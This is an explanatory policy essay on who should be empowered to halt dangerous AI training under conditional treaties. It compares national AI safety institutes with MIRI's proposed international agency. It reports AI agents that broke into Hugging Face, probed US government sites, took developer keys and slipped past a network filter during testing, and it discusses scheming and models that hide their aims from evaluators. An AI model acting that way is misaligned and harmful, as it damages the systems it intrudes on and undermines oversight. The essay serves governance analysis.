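# AI safety institutes as the deciding authority in conditional AI halt treaties

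## Conditional halt treaties and who can stop a training run today

A conditional AI halt treaty is an agreement in which states promise to stop dangerous AI training once a named authority finds that humans are close to losing control of it. Until then, training continues under each country's existing rules. No treaty of this kind is in force. The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no mechanism for stopping a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023 and outlines a conditional treaty of its own.

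### The terms

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets these weights in two main stages. In pretraining, computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. A frontier training run is meant to produce one of the most capable models of its time, and it can keep many thousands of specialised chips busy for months. A developer can stop one stage and continue the other. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and Anthropic postponed pretraining. If a treaty referred only to "training", its parties could dispute whether either company had complied.

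Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to identify models with "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. The lowest among those that Scholefield and colleagues collected is 10^21, one ten-thousandth of the EU's figure.

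Such a threshold measures how much computation goes into a model. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk, but both links are rough and change over time. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would have regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. There is also a dispute about whether to count only pretraining or later stages too. Scholefield and colleagues still use the measure as a filter for picking out the runs that deserve a closer look.

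Loss of control means a state in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Britain commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, listed abilities that would bring it closer, including scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply), copying itself without help, hacking, and doing AI research. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models did things in testing that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. These incidents fall well short of loss of control, since people could still stop the models. A halt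 order would be useless once nobody could shut a system down, so a treaty body would have to act at some point between incidents like these and loss of control, and its finding would be partly a forecast.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. It matters to a halt treaty mainly because it would leave less time to act on a warning. Nobody claims that it has fully arrived. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help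 from AI, though people still ran the work.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester may ask the model questions about biology, give it a computer network to break into, or check whether it behaves differently when it appears to know it is being tested. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside firms and governments also run evaluations. Any deciding body would rely heavily on these tests, although the UK's institute has warned that they cannot currently be used to certify a system as safe.

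### The parts of the treaty

The conditional treaty outlined by Scholefield and colleagues has two layers. A compute threshold determines which models inspectors examine, and a halt follows only if one of those models turns out to pose "unacceptable risk", which includes malicious use and other malfunctions as well as loss of control. A narrower treaty could name loss of control alone. By contrast, Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a rule that requires measuring compute but not judging how dangerous a model is. Governments can sign a conditional treaty without first agreeing that the danger is close, but they have to agree on who will judge the risk.

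The deciding body is whoever has the power under the treaty to find that the condition is met. Its formal statement, the trigger finding, starts the halt. Scholefield and colleagues give this power to the AI safety institutes.

Under the outline, member states must ensure that development of the offending model stops, while work on other models continues. Such a halt would cause little disruption, but it might achieve little if three rival developers were a few months behind with similar models, since the finding against one model would be fair evidence about the next. A wider treaty would stop every training run above some level. The outline covers both military and civilian models, does not exempt an international research laboratory, and would need both the United States and China as members to work.

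Checking compliance mostly means tracking chips. Makers and sellers can report where their AI chips go, cloud companies can report who rents large amounts of computation, and states can look for undeclared data centres in satellite images, electricity use and customs records. Inspectors can also visit sites. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method and devices built into the chips as the least feasible, because the devices still need research. They suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, though the states would enforce the pause.

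The proposals give little detail on how a halt would end. Scholefield and colleagues include no separate rule for restarting. Under their proposal, the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose unacceptable risk, so presumably whoever imposed the pause would lift it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors, in a 2024 proposal for a framework convention, would keep their prohibition in place until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, and someone would have to announce that they do.

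### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. By early 2025 Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, South Korea and the EU had institutes or offices doing similar work. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these bodies. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. China was not a member and had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though other researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did comparable work. The British body, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside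 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It monitors AI development, evaluates models for risks to national security and public safety, works on safeguards, and shares its findings with allies. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press report that WSOC-TV carried on 30 November 2026. The British and American institutes advise and test, but neither can order a developer to stop training. The EU's AI Office comes closer to having that power because it enforces the AI Act, but the Act's strongest measures concern whether a model may be on the European market.

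### Who stopped training in 2026

The companies did. Every halt to frontier training that became public in 2026 was a decision by the developer about its own models.

OpenAI's first pause came out of an incident in July, when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that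 a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the pause as keeping a promise to step in when capabilities run ahead of safety work. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to restart, using its own rulebook and evidence it had gathered itself.

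One of the changes OpenAI made that month is a small conditional halt. Automated monitors watch its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious act surfacing. Help Net Security reports that if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. States would be much harder to persuade to pause a whole industry when in doubt than a company is to pause one workload that its own staff can quickly restart.

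The September pause was broader. On Friday 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys at the Department of Education, and in another they reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Hours later OpenAI paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, reported the two announcements together. A Press Trust of India report that month gave a more specific trigger, an agent that slipped past a network filter during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to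 have to pause again. News broke on 28 September that it had also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU summarised the concern as unauthorised behaviour in a more capable model.

Anthropic's delay differs in that no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the company's next model would move from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training a new model, it will not use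 that model in research on more capable successors, a step Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links to the fear of recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That seems a fair reading, but it means the best outside evidence for the pause comes from securities law, which is unrelated to AI safety.

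Some leaders of AI companies do not want the companies to be the only ones who decide. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on shared limits and prove their safeguards before crossing each one. They cited the competitive harm from the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they also say that laboratories alone should not decide how far AI surpasses people. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training runs, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Yet Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because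 authoritarian states might then get ahead. thezvi complains that Amodei has never said whether he would want a pause that included everyone, which a treaty would create.

Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with the big developers leaves them to police themselves. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that UK AISI believes, but is not certain, that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. That view is close to the kind of finding that would trigger a halt under a conditional treaty, but no treaty requires a halt in response, so no training run had to stop.

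Under a conditional halt treaty, someone must judge whether the conditions for a halt have been met, and there are three main options for who that should be. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the judgment to the AI safety institutes and their network, which already test the models. Other proposals, including those of the campaign group PauseAI and of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would create a new international body. Governments could also keep the decision themselves, with experts advising them.

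## The case for letting the AI safety institutes decide

The idea of giving the decision to the AI safety institutes comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, described the proposal in *Time* on 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won his second term. Barten expected it to be difficult to get China to sign, but thought Trump might be able to do it.

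Barten built on a policy paper in the journal Science, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect only when testers find a specified dangerous ability in a model. He proposed a treaty based on this idea. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control. He did not claim to know how close is too close, and would leave that to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries. He argued that someone will have to answer the question and that the institutes are in the best position to do so, because they already know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build them.

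Letting the institutes decide hands the hardest part of the treaty to somebody else, which one could object to, but legislatures routinely delegate in this way. They tell a drug regulator to keep unsafe medicines off the market and leave it to work out which ones are unsafe. This works because drug regulators have clinical trials, and it is much less clear that the institutes have anything comparable for loss of control.

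Barten did suggest letting developers go on building general-purpose AI if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002%, or one in 50,000. He described that as the level we accept for nuclear reactors. The treaty outline he later wrote with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin cites a figure five times looser, the US regulator's goal that a new reactor's yearly chance of core damage stay below one in 10,000. The difference hardly matters yet, because engineers can estimate such odds for a reactor from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody can do the same for an AI model.

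### What the institutes would do

The March 2025 outline turns the article into a procedure. It covers more kinds of risk than the article, but a finding would stop only one model instead of all potentially unsafe training.

The institutes would begin by setting the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would also let them revise it, decide how to count the operations, and add other measures if computation alone proves a poor guide. This would give the institutes real power, because changing the threshold changes which companies the treaty covers. There are precedents for giving officials this power. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office revise its threshold, and Biden's executive order gave that job to the Secretary of Commerce. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. An annual meeting of diplomats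 would struggle to keep up if the threshold needs revising as often as Heim and Koessler believe.

Models above the threshold would then face audits during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. Today's government tests mostly come later. The British and American institutes' joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 were pre-deployment tests, which inform a decision about release. A treaty that stops training needs a warning before training ends. The interval matters too, because if the institutes check a three-month run monthly, a model could train for almost four weeks past the point at which they would have objected.

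The auditors would also need to see inside the model. In a black-box test, the tester sends inputs and reads the outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works on an input) and the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result), and can train the model further to see what it is capable of. Grey-box access lies in between. Scholefield and colleagues require grey-box or white-box access for audits by institutes or other public bodies. Such access seems essential for assessing the risk of loss of control, since a model that hides its aims might give good answers.

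The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards, works out how each could cause harm, and gives evidence that its precautions keep the risk below a set limit. UK AISI has been working on sketches of such arguments with two frontier developers and several research groups, and has published one, on hacking ability, with the Centre for the Governance of AI.

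Private firms could do the rest of the auditing. Accredited auditors would check the developer's information security, since thieves who copied the weights could continue training elsewhere despite a halt. They would also review its risk management, including its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, assesses safety culture by visiting plants, reading their procedures and interviewing staff about how they understand the dangers. Scholefield and colleagues do not say who would accredit the private auditors.

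The outline gives little detail on how the institutes would decide to halt development. In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give the authority to pause development to the international network of institutes. Their provisions refer only to "AISIs" and do not specify whether one institute is enough, a majority must agree, or all must agree. There is no lead institute, deadline or appeal. If one institute is enough, any member can stop a rival's model, but if all must agree, the developer's own government can prevent a halt by having its institute refuse.

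The provisions have a second gap. They require the institutes to be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that it does. Suppose three institutes are satisfied and two are unsure. None has found the model dangerous, but as a group they are not convinced that it is safe, so it is unclear whether training may continue. This could be the usual case, since the evidence on loss of control is likely to be mixed.

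### Why national institutes

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed argument for public auditors. It compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, mainly in the United States, and scores each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The government does much of the auditing itself in nuclear plant cybersecurity, which averaged 2.66, and aviation, which averaged 2.43. Private auditors do most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices, which averaged 1.43.

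Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86 because people disagree so much about how dangerous it is. The bottom of that range is close to the score for power-grid cybersecurity (1.86) and the top is above nuclear, so the study isn't enough to determine how governments should audit AI in general. But a halt treaty addresses the extreme case, a model that might escape human control, so the upper end is the right comparison.

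For such critical risks, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved wherever the audit needs access to a model's internals. Government staff can hold security clearances, which matters because a report on how a model could help someone build a weapon is itself dangerous. An auditor whom the company chose and paid also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Scholefield and colleagues use this division of labour in their treaty. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because they describe who audits what without measuring whether the audits work, and they looked at civilian audits within single countries.

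Barten's point about independence from the companies rules out leaving the decision to the companies or to auditors they pay, but it gives no reason to prefer the British institute to a new international agency in Geneva, which would also be public. The clearances do favour national institutes, because national governments grant them and would be reluctant to clear the staff of an agency that also employed their rivals' citizens.

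Expertise is the stronger reason to start with the institutes, though they have less of it than the proposal needs. Stein and colleagues give what they call a rough estimate that auditing advanced AI in a large jurisdiction like the United States would take hundreds of public employees, with up to a dozen auditors on a single threat. The British institute, with its 100-plus technical staff, is fairly close to that number, but the American one is much further away. Its budget of about $10 million would pay for roughly 80 people at $122,000 each, the salary Stein and colleagues give for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst, and would leave nothing for computing.

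The know-how is also concentrated in a few institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published record of the network's three joint testing exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025, to classify what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform. Australia ran independent tests in the two later exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some independent tests in the last one, which the United States did not join. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

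Kenya's staff wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to spot the errors had the least control over the scoring. The record doesn't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. Either way, if the ten institutes had to vote on a trigger finding tomorrow, several would be voting on evidence they had not produced and could not reproduce.

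### Whether a network is faster

Supporters can still argue that an existing network is better than an agency that has yet to be created. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but its mandate did not grow under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty until 1968. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years will not want to wait that long. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a staged plan whose second phase is developing the institutes' network. The institutes would harmonise their tests, which suits companies that would rather not face different tests in every country. The institutes could also specialise, with one studying models' internals and another studying whether AI helps people acquire dangerous biological skills.

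Kristina Fort, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, makes a similar argument about AI standards. She thinks the institutes could write them faster than the established international standards bodies, though other countries might see the results as less legitimate. A halt order from the institutes would involve the same trade-off between speed and legitimacy, with much more at stake.

The international network of AI safety institutes finished its three joint exercises within about eight months of its first meeting, which is quick by diplomatic standards. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025, so the network has since either slowed down or stopped publishing its exercises. Late that year it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It also began with very little structure. CSIS's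 *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out that the 2024 Seoul statement behind the network sets no specific goals or mechanisms for working together, and IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists a secretariat and Chinese membership among the matters still to decide.

The institutes' head start covers only part of the job. They can already design tests, run them on models that companies hand over, and publish the results. Under the treaty they would also have to set a binding threshold, gain access to training runs that developers would rather keep closed, demand safety cases, and issue findings that oblige governments to act. The British and American institutes can only advise and test today, so each of these new powers would require domestic legislation as well as a treaty, which Washington and Beijing would have to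 negotiate whichever body it named. Choosing the institutes would save the years it takes to recruit staff and develop methods, but much less of the time spent on diplomacy.

### If each institute judges only its own country's models

Even with those powers, it is unlikely that every institute could examine every model. The deepest tests involve trade secrets and sometimes classified information, and an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. Scholefield and colleagues take this point from *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which summarises an expert workshop on what the institutes could do. They propose mutual recognition, in which each institute accepts the others' evaluation results as if it had done the tests itself. For countries with no institute, or too few resources, they suggest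 regional ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) includes a table of possible joint work between the British institute and the EU's AI Office, which shows how allies might divide the testing. It lists mutual recognition of results and joint tests of models already on the market under collaboration. Tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model, including those a halt would depend on, are listed under separation, so each side would do them alone.

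If each institute judged only its own country's models, most members of the network would mainly receive other institutes' results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so the American institute alone would make the finding on most frontier models outside China, and a Chinese body would make it on the Chinese ones. Institutes would also dispute which of them should judge a model. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California, and its staff might design a model in one country and train it in another.

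Mutual recognition works well for goods like toasters, because a country gains little from certifying a faulty one. But a country that halts its leading frontier AI developer bears most of the loss, while a missed alarm could harm everyone. Other governments should therefore give much more weight to a country's finding that its own model is dangerous than to a finding that it is safe. If the American institute declared an American model too dangerous to continue, almost nobody would suspect it of bias, because the finding would hurt its own side. If it cleared the same model, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the result, as Washington would if China cleared a Chinese model. This is a problem because the treaty is meant to prevent dangerous models from being wrongly cleared.

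Allies have already found a partial way around this. The British institute took part in testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American models, so a model's home institute need not be the only one to judge it. The Oxford table also proposes that institutes interpret the same evaluation separately when the methods are uncertain. A second institute could then check the reasoning behind a clean result without access to the model. It would still need to see the evidence, and the evidence on a model that may be close to loss of control would include details of what the model can do and how to make it do it. Britain and the United States might share that with each other, but neither has any practice in sharing it with China, whose participation the treaty requires.

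## The case for a new international body

An international agency with its own inspectors could examine American and Chinese models under the same rules, so neither country would have to take the other's word. The most detailed plan for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say that it is an illustration and that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

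### MIRI's draft agency

The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Its members would promise never to develop artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the drafters set fixed limits well below today's frontier:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
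|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report to the ISIA before starting; the ISIA may monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling in the ISIA draft is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later version of the treaty estimates that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above the EU's threshold, starting with GPT-4. The ISIA draft would have forbidden all of them. The draft's definition of a training run also covers reinforcement learning, so members could not argue about whether a pause like OpenAI's counted.

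This treaty would stop frontier training as soon as it took effect, whether or not anyone had found that loss of control was near, so it is not a conditional halt treaty. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher explained the reasoning by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but cannot see it, and so should brake now. A conditional treaty would have the driver wait until an expert passenger thinks the edge is near. But only a government that already shares MIRI's fears is likely to sign a treaty that halts frontier training immediately. Whether a fixed limit is better than an expert judgment depends largely on how much proof a halt should need.

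The draft matters here mainly because Article IV gives the ISIA power over the middle band of runs. Before such a run starts, the country must send the ISIA all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and must let ISIA staff see the data under supervision. If the ISIA does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the ISIA can extend that period as often as it likes, and the country can appeal an excessive delay. During the run, the ISIA can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If its monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to "a training run or class of training runs" until it judges that continuing is safe.

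The ISIA would fill several gaps in the procedure that Scholefield and colleagues outlined for the safety institutes. It would see the model during training, and it could stop similar runs by rival developers, whereas the institutes' finding would stop only one model. It is also clear who would lift the pause. However, the draft treaty does not define "worrisome", and a company that had spent a great deal on a run would have a strong reason to dispute the term's meaning. The ISIA would also keep what it learned about a declared run confidential unless it found a breach of the treaty. Worrisome behaviour in a run below the limits is not a breach, so the ISIA could halt a country's run without showing the other members why. That protects trade secrets, but it would do little to reassure a government that suspected the ISIA of favouring a rival.

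### Who would run the agency

Article III gives the ISIA three organs. A conference of all member states, each with one vote, would meet at least once a year and set the budget. The Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) would hold seats by right, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat would do the daily work under a Director-General.

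The council would appoint the Director-General by a two-thirds majority for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the Director-General by the same majority. If all 15 members voted, a candidate would need ten votes. No permanent member would have a veto, and the five together could not block a candidate whom the other ten supported.

Article IV lets "the ISIA" pause training but doesn't specify which organ decides. The Director-General seems most likely to hold this power, since the people monitoring the training run would work for the secretariat. But the council oversees the secretariat and decides most matters by simple majority, so a government that wanted an order cancelled would presumably ask the council to overrule the Director-General. The draft should settle this, because a pause could take effect much sooner with one official's signature than after a meeting of 15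 governments.

The Director-General has one emergency power that clearly needs nobody's consent in advance. If waiting would pose a security risk, he or she can change the FLOP limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council must try for consensus, but if it has none after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would stop every run between the two figures for a month. In effect, this is a second power to halt training, and it is broader than the first because it doesn't require a finding about any particular model.

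A member might ignore an order. Under the treaty's dispute procedure in Article XI, which borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country would have five days to answer a complaint. The council could then recommend sanctions and take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. However, any permanent member could defy the ISIA and then veto the Security Council's response. Other states could still act on their own under Article XII, which allows "protective actions" against a country pursuing superintelligence. These would have to end once the ISIA certified that the activity had stopped, or once the acting state decided that the threat had passed.

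MIRI changed the design within months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It keeps the same FLOP limits but replaces the 15-seat council with one that initially has two members and acts only by unanimous consent. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor runs and could pause one "if alarmed by its findings". According to MIRI's summary, a run in the monitored band also needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and any council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore prevent the other's run from starting, but the country hosting a run already under way could apparently veto an order to pause it, and a conditional treaty would depend on such orders.

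The second design is probably closer to what the United States and China would accept, since neither would have to answer to a council in which it held only one of 15 votes. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for even this agreement does not yet exist.

### Earlier drafts

Drafters before MIRI focused mostly on the limit and said much less about the agency. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposed a moratorium on training above an agreed amount of computation. At the time, several prominent people were calling for some kind of international body. Bengio wanted a "humanity defense organization", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had backed an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Yet the proposed treaty would only commit its members to negotiate the agency that would enforce the cap. Leaving the agency for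 later was reasonable for a cap, which needs inspectors to measure computation. A conditional treaty needs its agency from the start, because it has no way to begin a halt without a deciding body.

PauseAI proposes an agency like the IAEA, and large training runs would need its approval before starting. Under Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, an international commission would check that members kept to the treaty's cap.

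### The calls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the idea had spread from campaigners to heads of government. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

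Sources differ on how many signed it. *Statement* (2026), by Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, gives the number as 22 countries, and an article in IPS Journal credits Finland, Norway and more than 20 others. The text has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish president's office gave the same total at the launch, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and left the call open for others to join.

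Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Like a conditional treaty, the call sets out a response for when AI systems reach a certain point, but the response is a meeting of states. The institution could not halt anything itself, and any halt would depend on what the states agreed at that meeting. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

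The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, and Trump told the General Assembly that week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Of the ten members of the safety institutes' network, Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore had a leader among the signatories, but Britain and the United States, which have the most experience testing frontier models, did not.

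The second call came on 13 October, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking skills. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which draws on Reuters, says the body would set standards for containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. It would also keep a register of significant security incidents, and the register should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from external networks at first. These proposals don't include a power to stop training, but the register could help whoever held that power by showing whether escapes were becoming more frequent or more serious. At present most of that information comes out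 only when a company chooses to publish it.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018, had made a similar appeal in *Time* on 17 September. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In neither case can an international agency order a halt. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, while the World Health Organization can declare an emergency but can't make a government close a border or a laboratory. An AI agency with the same powers would warn and verify, and leave the halt to governments. Robinson would go further. She is a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that has wanted an international AI safety body since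 May 2023. In November 2026 she told Irish radio that AI had "gone far enough" and said "Pause it definitely", as The Journal reported in *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

Of these proposals, only the MIRI texts and PauseAI's proposal clearly give a new body power over individual training runs. The politicians who have endorsed an international agency have a much weaker one in mind, which suggests that an agency with the power to halt would be harder to win support for than the list of signatories implies.

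### Why one agency might be better

A single agency, the ISIA, would leave no doubt about who decides. It would have one head, one set of rules and one place to appeal. The same people would judge all models, so there would be no disputes about which country's institute should judge a Google model. The institutes' network has no lead institute, so a developer facing a halt could look for a member that took its side.

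A new agency would also not belong to any one government. A minister can rename an institute, cut its budget or dismiss its director, whereas removing the ISIA's Director-General would take a two-thirds vote of an international council. This matters most when the agency finds that a powerful country's leading company must stop. Officials of the American institute would have to announce such a finding to their own government, which has promised not to slow AI down.

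International officials can also have legal protections that national civil servants lack. Under treaties on privileges and immunities, a state generally agrees not to prosecute an agency's staff for their official acts or search its offices and files. This would be useful to an inspector whose report had cut a company's value by billions. The protection isn't automatic, and when the IAEA's Board of Governors approved such an agreement, it invited members to accept it "if they see fit". Article III of the ISIA draft has no immunity clause, and a serious treaty would need one that bound every member from the start. Even then, immunity would not stop a government from refusing inspectors visas or withholding its share of the budget.

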